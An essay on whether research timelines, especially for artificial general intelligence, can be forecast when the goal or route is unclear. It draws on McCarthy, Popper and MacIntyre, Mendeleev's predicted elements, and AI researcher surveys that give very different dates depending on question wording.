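# Whether a research timeline can be forecast when the goal or the route is unknown

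## What a timeline forecast needs: a goal, a distance, a route and a speed

A research timeline is an estimate of when a research programme will reach its goal, such as running a power plant on nuclear fusion or building a machine that matches people at intellectual work. Such estimates are part of technology forecasting, which became a separate field after the Second World War. The US Army Air Forces surveyed future military technology in 1945. In the 1950s and 1960s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi technique, in which a panel of experts answers the same questions over several rounds and moves towards a consensus.

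Funders still want timelines. Good Science Project, a group that campaigns for changes in science funding, says they treat research like a train schedule, expecting innovations to follow set routes to clear destinations and arrive on time, and researchers to supply a detailed roadmap before they start. The group objects that a project's eventual impact often has little to do with its predicted impact. Some research does run to schedule, however, and the disagreement is about what a project needs before a schedule for it can be meaningful.

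### Two claims

The route claim is that useful predictions become possible once researchers understand the mechanism that would produce the result and can see the route to it. The goal claim is that nobody can estimate time or distance while the goal is poorly defined.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, told lay readers in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that most AI researchers believed human-level intelligence required new fundamental ideas, and that therefore nobody could predict when it would come. This conclusion depends on a further premise, that nobody can date the arrival of an idea they do not yet have. Technology forecasters often proceed as if that premise were false, predicting a level of performance, such as the speed of an aircraft or the number of transistors on a chip, without stating the route engineers will take to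 reach it.

The claim that a forecast needs a clear goal comes up most often over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most cognitive work. *Current average AGI estimate* is an undated web page that collected guesses at when AGI will arrive. One person invited to guess declined, saying bluntly that "if the object of the prediction is so vague, any prediction is meaningless." A critic quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten also thought "timelines to AGI" too vague to make sense. The critic argued that people living before the industrial revolution would have done better to work out what it would look like, and which industries would benefit first, than to guess its date.

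*Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, contains a partial reply to the goal claim. It concedes that some aspects of AI progress are hard to quantify, but suggests that they may still be open to accurate forecasts, since pooled human judgment has done well in geopolitical forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked, describes the same line of research as a finding about well-specified questions. A question such as "will these two countries sign a treaty by June?" can be hard to measure in advance and still have a clear answer afterwards. The reply is weaker than it looks because the goal claim is about questions that lack a clear answer even afterwards.

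### The terms, on one journey

Suppose a woman is driving to her cousin's farmhouse for the first time. The *endpoint* is what she is aiming for, which is to be at the farmhouse. (A research programme has an endpoint even if nobody can yet describe it exactly.) The *success test* is a rule, fixed before she leaves, for deciding whether she has arrived. Here, the rule is that the gate has the number 14 on it. The *mechanism* is the causal principle that can bring about the endpoint, in her case a car that runs on roads. The *route* is the list of remaining steps, with a known way of carrying out each. She has to take the motorway to the third exit, follow the valley road and turn left at the church. *Distance* is the work that remains, in some measurable unit, and *speed* is how much of it she covers in a given time (an hour for her, a year for a research programme). With 120 kilometres to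 go at 60 kilometres an hour, she will arrive in two hours.

Without directions, the driver can't say when she will arrive, even though she still knows her speed and would recognise the gate. But she can work out a minimum time if she knows that the farmhouse is 80 kilometres away in a straight line. No road to it can be shorter than that, so at her speed the drive will take at least an hour and twenty minutes.

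Now the driver has her directions back but no address, and she is looking for "somewhere nice in the valley". She can still drive the valley road, but she may pass several places that one passenger would call nice and another would not. Her arrival time depends on which passenger decides.

A research field can also know the mechanism without knowing the route. It can understand the principle it relies on for decades before anyone works out the engineering.

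### Recognising success and knowing what would produce it

A test for success does not show how to achieve it. Anyone can tell whether a combination lock has opened, but this helps very little in opening it. People confuse knowing the goal with knowing the route because an exact goal feels like progress. Once a programme has one, its members can write plans, set milestones and put a year next to each, even if nobody knows how to carry out a single step.

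The opposite gap also occurs, when researchers build something without an agreed definition of the goal. In 2023 a research team claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in one of the leading AI models of the day. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence. They had no shared test to settle the question.

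Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine that could pass for human in typed conversation should count as intelligent. McCarthy called this test one-sided. He held that a machine that passes is intelligent, but that an intelligent machine might fail because it knows too little about people to imitate one. If he is right, a forecast of the year a machine will pass gives only a latest date for machine intelligence, which might arrive years earlier.

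Forecasters can easily mistake the ability to recognize progress for the stronger ability to measure the distance to a goal. In discussing programs that search through many possibilities, McCarthy distinguished between functions that estimate a position's distance from the goal and simpler rules that compare two positions and pick the one that is an advance. He thought the simpler rules might be more useful, and they may well be enough for a program choosing its next step. A forecaster needs the estimate of distance, because a child who hears "warmer" in a game of hot and cold still doesn't know how many steps are left.

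### Why the claims are compatible

The two claims are compatible, though people often argue them against each other. The route claim gives sufficient conditions for a useful forecast, while the goal claim gives a necessary condition for any forecast. They could conflict only over a programme with a visible route and no defined goal. On a strict reading, no such programme exists, because a route is the list of steps that remain before the endpoint, and nobody can say where the list stops without some way of recognising the endpoint. McCarthy's negative version of the route claim is more demanding, because it rules out forecasts wherever the route is missing, but it is also consistent with the goal claim. Together, the two require a forecaster to have both a goal and a route.

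So the remaining dispute is about cases where people have partly defined the goal and can see part of the route. A partly defined goal can still support a rough forecast. If our driver wants to reach any village on the coast road, and the villages lie between 60 and 180 kilometres away, she will arrive in one to three hours. She can use that range to decide whether to pack lunch, but it is too wide for booking a table at a restaurant.

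A partly known route is harder to reason about because a list of what is missing looks like a plan. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. It measures the distance to AGI by the time needed to solve each of them, and acknowledges that this time is hard to predict because progress in basic science is hard to predict. The essay identifies problems to solve along the way but not the steps that connect them, so its list is useful but not yet a route by the definition above.

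The table sorts four programmes by how exact the success test is and how much of the route is in view.

| | Route visible | Route hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Success test exact | Genome sequencing: read the letters of human DNA, with a laboratory method that already works on short stretches | Fusion power: a plant that delivers more electricity than it uses; physicists know the reaction but lack some of the steps to a working plant |
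| Success test vague | AI improved by scaling: apply more computing power and data to a known method until the result counts as "general" | AI as conceived in 1956: machines as intelligent as people, by means that nobody had yet found |

Under both claims, genome sequencing could be forecast and the AI of 1956 could not. McCarthy (2004) recalled that all the early workers in AI took human level as their goal, so they had an endpoint, but they had no agreed test for it. Fusion meets the goal claim but not the strict version of the route claim. Scaling is harder to classify. Its test is vague, which leaves the end of the list of steps open, so a "visible" route can only mean that engineers know what to do next, and even that is disputed. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company was confident it knew how to build AGI (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with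 AGI timelines in 2025?*). More than a year later, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) still found no clear evidence to settle the argument between those who expect AGI soon and those who don't.

### Speed without distance

Much of the public argument about AI is only about speed. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had said that eyeballing the rate at which capabilities were rising would make one expect AGI by 2026 or 2027, and critics replied that progress had stalled. Steve Newman, a software engineer, responded around the end of 2024 in *AI is Racing Forward*, on his blog Second Thoughts. He used the image of a speedboat crossing the Pacific to argue that both sides were focused on the wrong quantity, since arrival depends on the remaining distance as well as the speed.

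He also argued that observers misjudge the distance because they test AI on tasks that are easy to test, with little context and clear right answers, and those are also the easiest tasks to train it on. He imagined a robot that wins Olympic gold in downhill skiing, then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to win every event until someone notices that it has never tried a sport with an opponent or a teammate. Its wins so far are little evidence of how it would do in those sports.

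The distinction between speed and distance seems obvious to me once stated, but Newman's conclusion that AGI "is not near at hand" is open to dispute.

One reader commented under Newman's post that untested abilities are a serious problem for anyone predicting a date, but do not show that the date is far off. Another argued that several of his examples, such as reminiscing with an old friend, require access to records more than greater intelligence. Newman called his evidence suggestive but not proof, and when he compares the remaining distance to the width of the Pacific, he is guessing at something he says nobody can see.

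If research keeps speeding up, not knowing the distance matters less for forecasting the date. Suppose a programme covers one unit of work in its first year and doubles its speed every year. It will have covered 31 units after five years and 1,023 after ten, so 33 times as much work takes only twice as long. At a constant one unit a year, the same amounts of work would take 31 and 1,023 years. People who expect AI to keep accelerating can therefore be badly wrong about the distance but only moderately wrong about the date. This holds only if the speed measures progress on the kind of work that remains. For example, a robot that doubles its skiing score every year may be no closer to playing tennis.

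The distance can also change without any research progress, if people redefine the goal. In *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy set out to describe the distance as the tasks that lie between present programs and human-level ones, whatever method researchers choose. He complained that slow progress had led many people to redefine AI so that humans kept part of the job, which leaves fewer tasks to complete.

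More often, the distance to the goal grows. In *The AI Progress Paradox*, an earlier Second Thoughts post, Newman argued that people discover the full extent of some problems only as they solve them. His main example was self-driving cars in 2023, sixteen years after a promising US government contest for driverless vehicles. By then, Waymo and Cruise cars had covered millions of miles without a driver, and new obstacles kept appearing. Pranksters disabled cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and one car stopped in wet concrete. Engineers could not have encountered these problems earlier, because a car that can't stay in its lane doesn't get far enough to run into them.

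A measure of the remaining work can mislead even when it looks precise. The share of domains in which an AI system outperforms people is easy to count, for example, but Sarma and colleagues point out that a system ahead in 80 percent of domains might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 percent.

### What makes a forecast good

A good forecast can be scored. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 70 percent to "a fusion plant will supply the grid by 2040" gets 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it does not. Scoring needs a success test and a deadline so that someone can record the 1 or the 0. For AGI, forecasting platforms write their own concrete criteria. Sarma and colleagues warn that this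 narrows the goal, and probably makes the predicted dates earlier, because a narrower goal is easier to reach.

The probabilities should also be calibrated, meaning that about 70 percent of the events a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance should happen. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and there are none yet for AGI. A good record on short-range, well-specified questions is some reassurance, but Sarma and colleagues doubt that it carries over to long-range, fuzzy ones.

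A forecast has to be narrow enough to guide a choice, as well as calibrated. Anyone can be right by giving a wide enough range, but "some time between next year and 2100" is too wide to help with most decisions. How narrow the range must be depends on the choice. Sarma and colleagues think it matters little for government planners whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. But those three years could determine whether a company should sign a three-year lease on a data centre.

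Planners may also need forecasts that are conditional on what governments and investors do. The RAND report recommends these because an official who knows only that an event has a 20 percent chance can't tell whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance. The report also proposes triggers that don't depend on a date. For instance, if AI systems become able to complete several-week software projects on their own, officials should revise any plan that assumes a long wait.

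## Whether a discovery can be predicted before it is made

McCarthy thought nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive because it needed ideas that nobody yet had. The philosopher Karl Popper argued more generally that nobody can scientifically predict future scientific knowledge. Another philosopher, Alasdair MacIntyre, argued that it makes no sense even to speak of predicting a radically new idea. If they are right, researchers who still need such an idea may be unable to forecast their progress, however clear their goal is.

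### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

Popper was attacking historicism, his name for theories that claim to foretell the course of human history from its laws, patterns or trends. Marx's claim that capitalism must give way to socialism is a standard example. Popper had developed the main arguments of *The Poverty of Historicism* by 1935, but in the preface of 1957 he admitted that they showed only that historicism was a poor method. He then offered a refutation in five steps, which McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives in roughly this form:

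1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicism, which needs such a theory, collapses.

McDonough illustrates the reasoning with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would soon make mass starvation inevitable. Malthus relied on the science of his day and could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and controlling population.

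The argument depends mainly on the premise that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper's reason, quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." Anyone who knew today exactly what tomorrow's discovery was would already have made it. Popper found this convincing but conceded that it was not a proof. His formal proof, published in *The Open Universe* in 1982, was meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, a machine that worked out on Monday the result it was due to reach on Friday would have reached it on Monday. An outsider with a faster machine might still predict Friday's result, but humanity has no such outsider to consult. Popper drew the same conclusion about whole societies, according to the Stanford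 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*.

Someone who thinks the future is already fixed can still accept Popper's premise. McDonough traces the premise to Popper's belief that the world is unpredictable, more like a cloud than a clock, but it doesn't depend on that belief. MacIntyre imagined computers whose every movement had a complete electronic explanation, and pointed out that they would be no better than people at predicting their own new concepts.

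Popper ruled out predictions of history only to the extent that new knowledge may influence the events in question. He allowed conditional predictions, such as an economist's claim that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. His argument therefore hardly applies to some engineering schedules, such as the opening date of a road tunnel, which depends very little on anything engineers have yet to learn. It applies much more to the date of a successful theory of quantum gravity, which depends almost entirely on new knowledge. Most research programmes fall somewhere between the two.

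Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then nobody has any of it now. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Popper's premise likewise doesn't show that any unforeseen discoveries are coming. The article accepts that they probably are, since the past has been full of them. So the argument depends on historical evidence, and Popper was wrong to say he had "strictly logical reasons" for his conclusion.

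The article also objects that we may be able to know some important future developments even if nobody can know all of them. I think this objection matters more for research timelines, because forecasting when one laboratory will solve one problem doesn't require knowing every future development in science.

*Predictability and the growth of knowledge* (Lagerspetz 2004, in *Synthese*) defends Popper's argument against some of its critics but concludes that the argument itself rests on a weak form of historicism. One possible basis for that charge is that Popper, by the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, thought it extremely likely that knowledge would go on shaping history as it had before. This projects a past pattern into the future, and if Popper may do that, a forecaster can reasonably ask to project other patterns.

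### MacIntyre and the wheel

In chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre argued that social scientists and managers cannot predict society in the way their claims to expertise require. He borrowed an example from Popper in which a man in the Old Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. The first man struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it by describing it.

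The argument is that predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and that the first person to say what a radically new invention is has thereby invented it. It follows that nobody can predict such an invention before someone invents it.

MacIntyre limited his claim to the "radically new" because people do predict some inventions. Jules Verne wrote about flying machines before anyone had built an aeroplane. MacIntyre replied that anyone who has the concepts of a bird and a machine can combine them, so a flying machine is new but not radically new. He also distinguished rational prediction from foretelling. Mother Shipton, a legendary English prophetess, may be said to have foretold aeroplanes in the sixteenth century, but she had no grounds for doing so.

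The restriction deals with the Verne counterexample but leaves the argument hard to apply. MacIntyre gave no test for how new an idea has to be, and with hindsight almost any invention looks like a combination of familiar things. Even the wheel may not qualify, because a Stone Age hunter who had dragged a sledge and watched a log roll downhill already knew some of the ideas behind it.

MacIntyre added an argument from mathematics. In 1936 the logician Alonzo Church showed that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula in a system rich enough for arithmetic, whether the formula has a proof. MacIntyre inferred that no computer program could identify even some of the unproved formulas that mathematicians will prove within ten years. But Church's result rules out only a procedure that is right about every formula. It leaves open whether a program could often be right about a few,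 perhaps by comparing them with recently proved theorems. MacIntyre knew that the matter was disputed, and he claimed only that he could make no sense of such prediction, not that he had proved it logically impossible.

Other philosophers had already disputed an earlier version of MacIntyre's argument. In *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), MacIntyre held that scientific explanation requires a kind of predictability that social life lacks. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this position, which she took to imply that there could never be any social science. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of it but thought the argument could be made without appealing to unpredictability. He held that many human events are unpredictable because they consist partly of how the people involved interpret themselves.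 Something similar happens in research when the people in a field change their minds about what they are looking for.

### Describing an invention by what it does

The main reply to MacIntyre is that an invention can be described by its parts and how they work together (a *specification by construction*) or only by what it does (a *specification by function*). The Stone Age man could have predicted that someone would find a way for one person to move a load that then took ten people. He could have done so without having a word for a hub and without inventing anything. In the terms of the drive to the farmhouse, he would have had a success test but no mechanism or route.

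Television is the usual example. Mises Wire mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted it without understanding how to make a television set. They could describe a device that shows distant events as they happen, and John Logie Baird demonstrated one in London in 1926. MacIntyre could answer that television, like the flying machine, only combines familiar ideas. That is true of its function, but people can also describe a function that requires a radically new idea to achieve. A surgeon in 1800 could have predicted that someone would find a way to stop wounds from festering. The solution depended on the idea that microbes cause infection, but the surgeon could have made the prediction without it.

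A functional prediction, however, doesn't specify which invention will serve the function. A boat or a tame ox would also have let one person move the load, so the Stone Age man would not have been predicting the wheel in particular. The difference wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted the load moved, but it would matter a great deal to anyone trying to predict what else the invention would change, since tame oxen would change a society in different ways from potter's wheels.

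A function can also be clear but impossible to achieve. Inventors described perpetual motion machines in detail for centuries before physics showed that none could work. So the surgeon of 1800 needed some reason to think festering was preventable. MacIntyre's demand for rational grounds still applies, even though his argument about the wheel has been answered.

Some discoveries have no function that anyone could have described beforehand. Wilhelm Röntgen found X-rays in 1895 while studying electrical discharges in glass tubes, and nobody had been looking for rays that could photograph bones. MacIntyre's own examples include special relativity and Luther's doctrine of justification by faith. The functional reply covers only discoveries that somebody already wants. Because a research programme aims at something, the reply usually covers its endpoint, but it may not cover the discoveries needed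 along the way.

Mendeleev's missing elements and the Higgs boson seem to be stronger counterexamples, because scientists predicted far more than a function. In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in his periodic table to predict undiscovered elements and estimate their atomic weights and densities. In 1964 Peter Higgs and other physicists published the theory that implies the boson, a particle connected with how other particles get their mass. Experimenters at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, announced its discovery in 2012.

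Popper knew of such cases and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, was fond of citing Neptune. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently calculated its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle found it with a telescope. These cases don't refute Popper, because the new idea came with the prediction. Mendeleev described germanium in predicting it, as the Stone Age man did with the wheel, so by 1871 others could already use the concept. He predicted that chemists would find a substance to match it. Nobody in 1850 could have predicted the periodic table in the same way. But much of science consists of looking for things that someone has already described, and predictions that they will be found can have solid grounds.

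### Content, occurrence and date

A forecaster can try to predict the *content* of a discovery (what it will be), its *occurrence* (that someone will make it) or its *date*, and may be able to predict one but not another. Adams and Le Verrier used Newton's mechanics to predict Neptune's existence and position, but they could not have used it to predict when an astronomer would look there with a telescope.

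Le Verrier later tried the same method on Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from predictions. He proposed an unseen planet closer to the Sun, which came to be called Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades and found nothing, because it doesn't exist. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with general relativity, a radically new idea that Le Verrier couldn't have predicted.

It is also possible to predict that a discovery will happen without predicting what it will be. For example, it is fairly safe to predict that physicists will find something surprising in the next thirty years, though nobody can say what. MacIntyre allowed for something close to this when he accepted that researchers, beginning with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, had explained why certain types of discovery are more frequent in some periods than in others.

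A person can also predict that something will happen without saying when. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, reports that the Soviet theorist Nikolai Bukharin thought Marxists could predict the direction of social change but not its timing, because they did not know the "velocity of the social processes". Such a forecast is very hard to refute because it has no deadline.

As far as I can tell, the wheel example rules out only predicting the content of a radically new idea by describing how it works. It doesn't rule out describing what a discovery would do, or predicting that it will be made when there is some reason to expect success. Sandberg (2021), in *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, likewise held that Popper's critique goes too far in places and that some forms of prediction remain possible.

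Its effect on dates is less direct. A forecaster with a route can list the steps and add up the time each will take. If one step is "have an idea that nobody has yet", the forecaster can't list the idea's contents or any later steps that depend on them. This supports McCarthy's pessimism about forecasts that follow a route, but not his wider premise that such an idea can't be dated at all. I know the post comes at about ten, even though I can't say what tomorrow's letters will contain. To date an idea without knowing its contents, a forecaster needs some similar regularity in when ideas arrive.

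The best rejoinder to the functional reply is that a functional specification doesn't provide that regularity. The Stone Age man can say what the invention will do, but nothing in his description supports his claim that it will be invented "within ten years". Even a full theoretical description may give no date. The table shows how long scientists waited for some of the things they had predicted.

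| Predicted object | Year of prediction | Year found | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 1871 | 1875 | 4 |
| Scandium | 1871 | 1879 | 8 |
| Germanium | 1871 | 1886 | 15 |
| Technetium | 1871 | 1937 | 66 |
| Neutrino | 1930 | 1956 | 26 |
| Positron | 1931 | 1932 | 1 |
| Pion | 1935 | 1947 | 12 |
| Higgs boson | 1964 | 2012 | 48 |
| Magnetic monopole | 1931 | not found | – |

Mendeleev predicted the first four in 1871 from the same table, and they were discovered between 4 and 66 years later. Technetium took 66 years because it is radioactive and almost absent from the Earth's crust. Chemists identified it only after physicists had learned to make new elements by bombarding old ones in a particle accelerator. Nobody knew about radioactivity in 1871, so Mendeleev could describe the element but had no way to estimate how long it would take others to develop the ideas needed to obtain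 it.

MacIntyre named three further sources of unpredictability, which matter more for forecasting dates than his argument about the wheel does. People can't predict the results of decisions they have yet to make, rivals hide their plans from each other, and accidents happen. At least two of these affected the search for the Higgs boson, in ways nobody could have predicted from the theory of 1964. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a larger collider that might have found the particle years earlier. In September 2008 an electrical fault damaged CERN's new collider nine days after its first beam, and repairs took more than a year.

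A forecast can also change the timing of what it predicts. McDonough points out that Marx gave capitalists a chance to fix capitalism's weaknesses by publishing his account of them. A forecast that a discovery is near could instead bring it about sooner by attracting money and people.

### Whether past discoveries can supply a date

The remaining option is a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar past cases. Suppose a physicist in 1964 wanted to estimate how long it would take to discover the Higgs boson. She knew that the time from prediction to discovery was one year for the positron, 12 for the pion and 26 for the neutrino, so she guessed a decade or two. The Higgs took 48 years, almost twice as long as the neutrino. Her guess would have been poor but still of some use, because it would have given her a reason not to expect the particle within a year.

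Popper would have objected that she was relying on a trend. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that for Popper a law holds universally, while a trend may change or reverse when the conditions behind it change, so a trend cannot support a scientific prediction. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because the solar system is well isolated, stationary and recurrent. Research is none of these, since its budgets, instruments and people keep changing. This is a good reason not to treat a base rate as a law. But Popper agreed that trends can be useful in practice, and a forecaster who gives probabilities claims only that they are useful.

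MacIntyre's chapter contains some evidence in favour of forecasting, although he used it to show how badly economists predict. He cited a study of economic forecasts produced for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1967 onwards. The forecasts used the most sophisticated economic theory available, but they were less successful than naive methods, such as assuming that growth would match its average over the previous ten years. The naive methods weren't necessarily good, but the result shows that a forecaster who understands very little can sometimes do better by projecting the past than an expert can with a theory. It is unclear whether this applies to discoveries, because a country's growth is measured every year and a particular discovery happens once.

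Choosing which cases to count is a serious difficulty. Our physicist of 1964 used only particles that experimenters had found. In a 1931 paper, Paul Dirac predicted the positron and described the magnetic monopole, a particle with a single magnetic pole. Experimenters found the positron within a year but have never confirmed a monopole. Leaving out the monopole makes discovery look quicker and more certain than it is, but to include it, the physicist has to decide how to count a wait that hasn't ended and may never end.

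She must also decide which past cases to compare with the Higgs boson. Like the positron, it was a predicted particle, but the positron turned up in a modest experiment on cosmic rays, while the Higgs boson needed a 27-kilometre accelerator. Someone who compared it with other large building projects would have expected a longer wait. The choice is harder for ideas like those McCarthy had in mind. Nobody knows what the missing idea is, so forecasters can compare it with past ideas only by what it is supposed to achieve. The obvious list of past ideas is also biased in the same way as the physicist's list of particles, because historians seldom write about ideas that people waited for and never found.

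## What a vague goal does to a forecast

Physicists in 1964 knew roughly what would count as finding the Higgs boson, but people who forecast artificial general intelligence don't agree on what would count as achieving it. If a research timeline can't be forecast when the goal is unknown, they can't give a date at all.

### The argument by its premises

The argument for the goal claim has three premises:

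1. The time until a programme reaches its goal is the remaining distance divided by the speed.
2. Nobody can measure a distance until someone has fixed its far end.
3. For some goals, such as AGI, nobody has fixed the far end.
4. Therefore nobody can give an arrival time for those goals.

The first premise is false as a general rule, because a forecaster can use a base rate without knowing any distance or speed. But she still needs a goal, because she has to recognise the event in past cases and say which event she expects next.

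The second premise is true of a single exact distance, but a forecast does not require one. The driver who would stop at any village on the coast road had no single endpoint, but she could roughly estimate her arrival time because she knew which villages were on the road.

How much of the conclusion holds depends on the kind of vagueness the third premise describes. People may use "AGI" for different but exact things, in which case asking them what they mean clears up the ambiguity. The term may also have no sharp boundary, like "bald", so that some machines clearly fall short and others are borderline. In both cases the forecast is less precise but still means something. If people have nothing definite in mind, though, no event could make the forecast right or wrong, and the conclusion follows in full.

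*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises about AGI are nearly impossible to verify because AGI has no clear definition. It adds that this vagueness is useful to investors and companies, because they can rebrand a broad promise after a disappointment, which is much harder with a narrowly defined product such as insulin. This is a good reason to distrust undefined forecasts from people who are raising money, but it doesn't show that a clearly defined forecast is impossible.

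### Forecasting every precise version

The obvious reply to the argument is to list the precise things "AGI" might mean, forecast each one, and report whatever holds for all of them. Some philosophers treat "bald" the same way. A man with no hair is bald wherever we draw the line, so it is true that he is bald even though nobody has agreed on one.

For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks that people do for pay. The median respondent thought that 21.5 percent were already automatable. The median forecasts gave an even chance of reaching 90 percent in 25 years and 99 percent in 50. Respondents therefore allowed as much time for the nine percentage points from 90 to 99 as for the 68.5 before them.

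Suppose "AGI" means a machine that can do some share of these tasks between 90 and 99 percent, and nobody has settled which. A machine that can do 99 percent can also do 90 percent, so the stricter version can't arrive first. For any year *t*:

P(99% of tasks by *t*) ≤ P(AGI by *t*) ≤ P(90% of tasks by *t*)

The right-hand side is 50 percent for 2043 and the left-hand side is 50 percent for 2068, so on every version the chance of AGI is at most even by 2043 and at least even by 2068. Someone whose plan ends in 2035 can use the 2043 bound without settling what AGI means. If the plan ends in 2055, they can't tell whether AGI is more likely than not by then without choosing a threshold.

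The reply works here because the list of versions has clear limits. The lower bound falls if someone adds a version that requires machines to master every occupation without exception, and the upper bound rises to 100 percent today if someone adds one that existing systems already satisfy. With both on the list, the only conclusion that holds for every version is that AGI may already be here or may be a century away. People who disagree about what AGI is are likely to disagree about which versions belong on the list.

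A forecaster can avoid this by stating which version of the goal the forecast covers. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. The post separately gives an even chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after AGI arrives. A single date for "AGI" could have meant either event.

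### Two wordings in the same survey

The best-known measurement of how wording affects AI forecasts comes from surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, which 352 machine-learning researchers answered in 2016. Most estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The others estimated when full automation of labour would arrive, meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and of full automation within 122 years.

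Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the questions in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. They assigned different wordings at random, and 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation. The date by which respondents gave an even chance was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. Because of the random assignment, the two groups should have held similar opinions on average, so a difference this large must come from the questions.

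A fourth round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the round as a survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the new dates as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation.

| Year of survey | HLMI, even chance by | Full automation of labour, even chance by | Gap in years |
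|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The order of the dates is even stranger than the size of the gap. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but all four surveys put it more than fifty years later.

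The exact years for full automation deserve some caution because of how the researchers calculated them. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and read off the year when the average reached 50 percent. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. These choices probably matter most for distant dates. In 2023 half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so a date 93 years ahead comes partly from the shape of the curve. But the curve can't explain the whole gap between HLMI and full automation, because the gap also appears at much nearer dates. In the same survey, HLMI had a 10 percent chance by 2027 and full automation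 had a 10 percent chance by 2037.

### Vague words or careless answers

The gap would be good evidence for the goal claim if it arose because respondents couldn't tell what the endpoint was. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Respondents may have thought that an occupation involves physical work and a task need not. They may also have taken full automation to mean that employers had adopted the machines, although both questions included an instruction to think about "feasibility, not adoption". In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi suggests a similar misreading, in which respondents expected people to bar AI from at least one job.

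The full-automation question is easy to misread as a question about adoption. In the RAND report, Sarma and colleagues say it requires economic deployment as well as capability, even though respondents were instructed to ignore deployment. The researchers who checked the report missed this mistake, so a respondent hurrying through the survey could easily have made it too.

The questions also differed in ways unrelated to the endpoint. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The full-automation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about surgery may well give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task".

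Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives a less flattering explanation in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He argues that many respondents had never thought about the question and made up an answer on the spot. He compares them with the people in a 2010 poll, who were more likely to support the right to serve in the military for "gays" than for "homosexuals", though they presumably knew that both words refer to the same people.

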